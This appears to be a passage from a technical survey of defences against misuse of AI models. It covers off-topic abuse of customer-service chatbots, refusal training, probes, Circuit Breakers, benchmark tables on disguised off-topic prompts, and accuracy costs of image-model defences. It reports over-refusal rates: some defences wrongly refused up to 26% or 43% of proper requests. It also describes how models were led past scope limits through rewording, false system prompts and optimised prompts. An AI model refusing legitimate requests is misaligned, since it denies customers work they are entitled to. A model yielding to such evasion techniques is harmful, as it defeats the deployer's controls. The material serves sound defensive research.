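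Other cases seem firmer. Fast Company reports that users got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to work as a general assistant between late 2025 and early 2026. Reddit users said the only barrier was a simple keyword filter. Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* recounts that in January 2024 a customer of the British parcel firm DPD simply asked its chatbot for a poem criticising the company and then asked it to swear. The chatbot did both, and DPD disabled it.

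*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) lists using customer-support bots for coding as one abuse of free AI services. It also describes relay services that forward other people's requests to a free product, and operators who switch accounts when an allowance runs out. Per-account limits therefore have the same weakness here as they do against image reprogramming.

### Teaching a model to refuse

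The assistant needs a general command of language to understand its customers, so the owner can't remove everything unrelated to shopping. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of making a model refuse unrelated requests. The simplest is to instruct it in the system prompt to answer only certain kinds of request. They also fine-tuned models on proper answers and refusals, and used preference training, which shows the model a preferred and a rejected reply to each request.

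Two other methods work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while reading a request. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations and decides whether to let the request through, without changing the model. Circuit Breakers, a method first developed to block dangerous answers, retrains the model with two losses. If r_old and r_new are the activations before and after training, the losses are

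- ‖r_new − r_old‖² for permitted requests
- max(0, cos(r_new, r_old)) for forbidden ones

The first loss term keeps the model's processing of permitted requests unchanged. The second falls to zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, which disrupts the answer. In one example, the model kept repeating "words TV". Yunis and colleagues count such output as a refusal, but a shop would have to replace it with a more polite message.

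The table gives their results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, in two roles. As a language assistant, the model may do tasks such as summarising and judging the tone of reviews. In the other role, it may only solve maths problems and work out the results of described functions. "Unfamiliar" requests are out-of-scope requests of kinds not used in training.

| Method | Language: proper requests refused | Language: unfamiliar requests answered | Maths: proper requests refused | Maths: unfamiliar requests answered |
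|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 58% | 16% | 72% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| Preference training | 1% | 46% | 1% | 22% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 21% | 16% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 46% | 26% | 36% |
| Probe | 19% | 9% | 4% | 7% |

These are off-topic requests that aren't designed to trick the model. For kinds of request that appeared in training, every trained method let through 5% or less, while the system prompt let through 30% and 67%. Fine-tuning generalised badly to other kinds, especially in the language assistant, which had learned to refuse only two kinds of request, compared with six for the maths assistant. Elsewhere in the study, fine-tuning worked much better when the refusals it trained on were more varied.

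As with image filters, wrongful refusals can outnumber the abuses a defence stops. If 1,000 of 100,000 messages are out of scope, a probe with the maths assistant's error rates would stop 930 of them and refuse 3,960 proper requests. At the language assistant's rates, it would stop 910 and refuse 18,810. Circuit Breakers refused the same number of proper requests as the system prompt alone, probably because its first loss preserves the model's existing behaviour, including its mistakes.

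An owner can also put a separate classifier in front of the model. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* trains one on pairs of system prompts and customer messages generated by another language model, so the owner needs no real conversations to start. Yunis and colleagues consider such classifiers brittle and easy to circumvent, but their experiments don't include one that takes only the text as input.

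More recent work tries to reduce what the owner has to specify. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) builds a gate from a model's activations using only examples of permitted requests, so the owner doesn't have to list forbidden tasks, a major difficulty for non-transferable learning. The paper warns, however, that wrongful refusals could affect some topics and groups of users more than others. *Steering to Say No* (2026) adjusts activations in models that handle both images and text. It reports consistently few wrongful refusals, whereas a model given a persona by a prompt often refused legitimate requests in some subjects.

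### Off-topic requests in disguise

The models in that comparison were small. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested much larger ones in 21 roles, such as a bank's helper or a scheduler of medical appointments, with a detailed system prompt for each. The off-topic requests were 3,351 exam questions. For the disguised versions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reworded each question to look relevant to the role while still asking for the same answer. These are results in English:

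| Model | Proper requests refused | Plain off-topic questions answered | Reworded questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 0.7% | 19.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
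| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated are highly unsafe. That description fits the open models but hardly fits Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered less than 5% of both kinds of question they should have refused and refused few they should have answered. In this test, a good system prompt was therefore an adequate defence for the best models of 2025. The result may not carry over to newer models, or to larger tasks than answering multiple-choice questions, such as writing a program.

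The rewording model was given the assistant's role but didn't revise its questions in response to the target's replies. The disguised questions therefore represent one reasonable attempt by a user, and a persistent attacker would probably do better. Lei and colleagues show examples in which a further transformation got coding answers from ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

A model that has answered one disguised off-topic question is also more likely to answer others in the same conversation. In the role of a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 answered 0.4% of plain off-topic questions and 31% of reworded ones. After it had answered one disguised question, it answered 47% of plain questions and 97% of reworded ones. Mistral's rate for reworded questions rose from 7% to 71%, though it still refused nearly all plain ones.

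Letting a model reason before it replied had no consistent effect on how many reworded questions it answered. The share fell from 76% to 7% for Qwen-3 (30B) but rose from 83% to 96% for the 32B version.

### A reminder after the customer's message

Lei and colleagues also tried a very cheap fix, which adds an instruction after each customer message telling the model to disregard the text above and return to its system prompt. The effect varied enormously:

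| Model | Proper requests refused, before → after | Reworded questions answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% → 1.7% | 95.8% → 14.6% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 15.4% → 13.8% | 76.1% → 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% → 1.8% | 36.7% → 26.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% → 43.4% | 62.7% → 6.2% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 26.3% → 62.9% | 81.8% → 30.7% |

The reminder helps Llama-3.3 with little downside, but it would make Flash-Lite refuse more than two in five proper requests. Language also matters, as the reminder raised Mistral's wrongful refusals on Hindi requests from 33% to 81%. Asking the model to restate the request briefly before answering led Flash-Lite to refuse fewer proper requests (18%), but let through 29% of reworded questions. An owner would have to measure both kinds of error for each model and language before using either fix.

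Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, helped less reliably. To find the vector, Lei and colleagues compared activations under the real system prompt with those under a reversed one that told the model to refuse proper requests and accept others. With Phi-4 acting as a bank assistant, steering reduced the share of reworded questions answered from 34% to 26% without increasing wrongful refusals. With Ministral acting as a medical scheduler, it reduced the share from 100% to 61%, but wrongful refusals rose from 23% to 35%. These are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, so they may overstate how well steering works.

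### Prompts optimised by an attacker

A prompt attack closely resembles adversarial reprogramming only when the attacker uses the model's replies to improve the prompt. Yunis and colleagues tested one such attack, along with several that use fixed, handwritten tricks. A second language model rewrites a request until the target complies, without needing access to the target's weights. Because the attack was expensive, they tried it on only ten prompts per category and limited the search to two rounds.

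In Yunis and colleagues' charts, the methods that act on activations, Circuit Breakers and the probe, resisted the attacks better than the system prompt and fine-tuning, which did poorly across them. The probe did best against the optimised prompts for an assistant that judges the tone of reviews, but it also tended to refuse legitimate requests. Yunis and colleagues judge that no method came close to perfect. They suggest that Circuit Breakers is harder to evade because it changes activations throughout the request, whereas fine-tuning and preference training mainly change them near the end.

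This attack still differs from an adversarial program because it optimises each request separately. One of the handwritten tricks, a false system prompt that permits the forbidden task, is more like a program because the attacker adds the same text to every request of one kind. Neither Yunis and colleagues nor Lei and colleagues tested a single prompt optimised to work for all of an attacker's requests. Such a prompt would be useful because an attacker who needs a second language model to rewrite every coding question already has a model that might be able to answer it.

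## How much accuracy does each defence cost?

A provider who installs a defence pays for it on every ordinary query, even if nobody ever attacks. Wang and colleagues proposed a way to score this trade-off in their 2019 paper on HRS, the defence that sends each query through randomly chosen parts of a network. They call it the defence efficiency score (DES):

DES = gain in defence rate / (loss of clean accuracy + 0.2)

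The defence rate is again the share of misclassification attacks that fail. The gain and the loss are both in percentage points, compared with the unprotected network. Random differences between training runs can make a protected network look as accurate as the unprotected one, or slightly more accurate. The added 0.2 points usually keep the ratio from becoming enormous or negative when this happens.

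### Working out the score

The unprotected CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 79.17% and a mean defence rate of 29.18% under PGD. HRS with two blocks of 30 channels raised the defence rate to 69.70% and lowered clean accuracy to 78.69%, so

DES = (69.70 − 29.18) / (79.17 − 78.69 + 0.2) = 40.52 / 0.68 ≈ 60

The table gives the same calculation for some of the other networks in the paper.

| Defence | Gain in defence rate | Loss of clean accuracy | Score | Score without the added 0.2 |
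|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRS, 30 × 30 channels | 40.52 | 0.48 | 60 | 84 |
| HRS, 10 × 10 channels | 31.85 | 0.24 | 72 | 133 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.74 | 1.13 | 8 | 10 |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 3.44 | 3.15 | 1 | 1 |
| SAP | 0.22 | 0.01 | 1 | 22 |

These scores are illustrations calculated from the paper's averages. The published mean scores under PGD are 35.43 for HRS, 7.37 for adversarial training, 6.17 for Gaussian noise and 0.81 for dropout. They differ from the illustrations because Wang and colleagues averaged over many versions of each defence, such as HRS with 5 × 5 to 30 × 30 channels, and attacked them all at a single strength. The defences rank in the same order in both sets of scores.

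How much accuracy a defence loses depends considerably on its strength. With the noise levels originally recommended for the Gaussian defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 60%. Wang and colleagues therefore used a tenth of that noise and got 78.04%, the accuracy on which the figures above are based.

### What the score hides

The score is unstable when a defence loses very little accuracy. SAP stopped almost no additional attacks, but without the 0.2 points added to its accuracy loss it would score 22, more than twice the score of Gaussian noise. For the 10 × 10 version of HRS, the paper lists a standard deviation of 0.27 points in clean accuracy, more than the 0.24 points the defence lost. Its score is 72, but it would be 187 if the accuracy were one standard deviation higher and 45 if it were one lower.

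The constant matters even more on MNIST because the accuracy losses are so small. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 0.02 points in the main experiments, so the constant makes up over 90% of the denominator. Wang and colleagues claim that HRS scores at least five times as high as other stochastic defences in most settings. Their table supports this for all three attacks on CIFAR-10 but for none of the three on MNIST. Under one of the MNIST attacks, Gaussian noise scored higher than HRS (82.76 against 74.90).

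The same loss of accuracy also increases errors by a larger proportion when the original network made few of them. HRS lost 0.19 points on MNIST, which increased the number of errors by a fifth, while the 0.48 points it lost on CIFAR-10 increased errors by only about 2%.

A defence can also score highly even when many attacks succeed. In the table, the smaller HRS network scores higher than the larger one although it stops about nine fewer attacks per hundred. HRS stopped 48.9% of PGD attacks with pixel changes of up to 8 (out of 255), while one adversarially trained network stopped 56.6% but lost 7.11 points of clean accuracy. If every such attack succeeds on the unprotected network, HRS scores about 72 and adversarial training about 8. An owner who cares more about stopping attacks than about avoiding ordinary errors could reasonably choose the network with the lower score.

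Nor does a good score mean that more protection will be equally cheap. Wang and colleagues compared HRS networks with one, two and three blocks, each with five channels. The storage is the same for all three, but the clean accuracy is not:

| Blocks | Clean accuracy | Attack success, changes up to 2 | Attack success, changes up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.78% | 16.4% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 78.74% | 10.0% | 81.2% |
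| 3 | 74.92% | 13.1% | 65.9% |

Adding the second block barely reduced accuracy. Adding the third reduced it by 3.82 points and stopped another 15.3% of the stronger attacks, or about 4% for each point of accuracy lost, but the weaker attacks became slightly more successful. This limits how far an owner can extend HRS by adding blocks.

### A matching score for reprogramming

All these scores concern misclassification. The matching measure for reprogramming would be

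loss of reprogramming accuracy / loss of clean accuracy

A score of 1 means the attacker and the owner lose the same number of percentage points. Nobody appears to have published such a score for any defence.

HRS can't be scored because the final accuracies in its test are missing. It loses 0.48 points of clean accuracy, so reducing the attacker's accuracy from 95% to 80% would give a score of about 31, and reducing it to 20% would give about 156. Either would be a good result, at least against an attacker with a fixed label mapping.

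Adversarial training can be scored because two studies report both the owner's and the attacker's accuracy. The Inception V3 that Elsayed and colleagues attacked in 2018 had a clean accuracy of 78.0% with ordinary training and 77.6% with adversarial training, a loss of 0.4 points for the owner. The attacker lost 0.01 points on MNIST. Dividing the attacker's loss by the owner's gives a score of about 0.03.

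The stronger training in the 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues costs far more. These are the ImageNet accuracies of the three architectures they used:

| Architecture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.75% | 48.42% | 21.33 points |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 60.49% | 15.64 points |
| XCiT-S12 | 82.00% | 70.60% | 11.40 points |

The ordinary ResNets came from one public library and the robust ones from another, so other differences in training may account for part of the gap. A provider that replaced an ordinary ResNet-18 with a robust XCiT-S12 would gain almost a point of accuracy, but the robust XCiT-S12 is still 11 points less accurate than the ordinary version, which the same provider could run instead.

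The next table divides the accuracy the attacker loses under each defence by the accuracy the model loses on its original task. The weak attacker uses a frame around the image and a random label mapping, while the strong attacker changes the whole image and learns an output layer.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10, weak attacker | CIFAR-10, strong attacker | Traffic signs, weak attacker | Traffic signs, strong attacker |
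|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.41 | −0.05 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| XCiT-S12 | 2.88 | 0.16 | 2.97 | 0.71 |

Against the strong attacker, adversarial training always reduces the owner's accuracy more than the attacker's, so it isn't worth adopting only to prevent reprogramming. An owner who already needs it to resist misclassification attacks also gets some protection from unsophisticated reprogramming, with no further loss of accuracy.

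This measure has its own weakness, because it ignores the accuracy an attacker could get by guessing. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training reduced the weak attacker's accuracy on ResNet-18 from 8.42% to 1.42%. That removed 94% of the attacker's advantage over guessing, yet the defence scores only 0.33. Anyone who publishes such scores should therefore also give the two accuracies.

### Costs that accuracy doesn't show

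The extra copies in HRS would expand ResNet 50 from about 100 megabytes to 3 gigabytes, at four bytes per weight. Storing that on a disk is cheap, but a service that answers quickly has to keep the model in GPU memory.

HRS may also slow down a busy service, even though it adds few operations per query. Wang and colleagues give no timings. Graphics processors are fast partly because they pass many images through the same weights at once. If 128 queries arrive together and each takes its own path, each channel receives only about four of them. The provider could send the whole batch down one path, but then the path would no longer vary between queries in that batch.

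A stateful detector does not reduce clean accuracy, but it takes work to set up. Zheng and colleagues had to train a separate encoder for each image size. The detector also delays every answer if it checks each query before the provider responds. The provider could answer first and check afterwards, but an attacker could then make a few more queries before losing the account.

A defence's own errors can also harm honest customers. A false alarm can make a customer lose an entire account, whereas a language model's wrongful refusal denies them one answer. Researchers' usual measures of clean accuracy include neither error, though both can matter more to a customer than an extra half a percentage point of wrong labels.

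Training a model to be useless for other tasks can also prevent uses that the owner later wants. *Non-Transferable Learning* gives the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on adults' data and prevents its use by teenagers. If the company later decides to serve teenagers, it has to train another model or undo the protection.

*Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (2022) describes a text classifier that performs poorly on forbidden data until an authorised user supplies a secret key. The method doesn't need labels for the forbidden data, which makes the defence easier to prepare. However, the owner has to distribute the keys and keep them secret, because anyone who obtains one can use the model on the forbidden data.

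How much accuracy or legitimate reuse a provider should give up depends partly on who is liable for misuse. Ye and colleagues ask whether liability for harmful output from a reprogrammed model lies with its developer, the designer of the prompt or the organisation that deployed it, and leave the question open. A provider who is liable has a reason to accept some loss of accuracy or reuse, but one who isn't may reject a defence that causes even a small loss.

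### The defences side by side

In the table below, an adaptive attack is one designed for the defence being tested. "Related" means researchers tested a similar kind of misuse but not a learned adversarial program. Accuracy losses are in percentage points of clean accuracy unless marked otherwise.

| Defence | Tested on reprogramming? | Attacker's access | Adaptive attack tried? | Effect | Cost |
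|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | No, theory only | White-box | No | Limits some tasks in a small two-layer network | More computing; effect on accuracy unknown |
| Adversarial training | Yes | White-box | No, but a learned output layer largely overcomes it | Median loss of 3 points for the strong attacker; about 20 to 34 for the weak one on XCiT-S12 | 0.4 in 2018; 11 to 21 for strongly robust models |
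| HRS | Yes, one study | White-box | Only for misclassification | Lower reprogramming accuracy; final figures unpublished | 0.48 on CIFAR-10; 30 times the stored weights |
| SAP, dropout, Gaussian noise | Yes, same study | White-box | Only for misclassification | Weaker than HRS | 0.01 to 3.15 on CIFAR-10 |
| Altering inputs | Related | Black-box | No | At most 2.1 points off the attacker's accuracy | Loss of image detail; not measured |
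| Returning only labels | Yes, on text | Black-box | Yes | Attacker still reached 69% to 95% | No loss of accuracy; customers lose confidence scores |
| Rounded or noisy scores, query limits | No | Black-box | No | Probably more queries, time or money for the attacker | Less precise scores; delays for bulk customers |
| Stateful detection | Yes | Black-box | Only a weak one that adds random noise; also a surrogate model | 68% to 97% of possible alarms without added noise; attacker still reached 76% to 82% | No loss of accuracy; false alarms, storage and searching |
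| Non-transferable learning | No | Both, with retraining or disguised images | Yes, but no adversarial program | Large drop on forbidden data, which attacks partly reverse | 2 on digits, 38 on DomainNet; lost reuse |
| SOPHON | No | White-box, with retraining | Other optimisers and longer training | Fine-tuned accuracy of 15% instead of 85%; up to 79% after longer attacks | 3.4 in the main experiment; lost reuse |
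| Secret keys | No | Users without the key | No | Poor accuracy on the original task without the key | Managing keys |
| System prompt for a language model | Related | Written prompts | Reworded questions, not adapted to replies | Large models answered 1% to 96% of disguised off-topic questions | 0.1% to 35% of proper requests refused |
| Trained refusals and probes | Related | Written prompts | A small test that optimised each request separately | Small model answered 4% to 72% of unfamiliar off-topic requests | 0% to 26% of proper requests refused |
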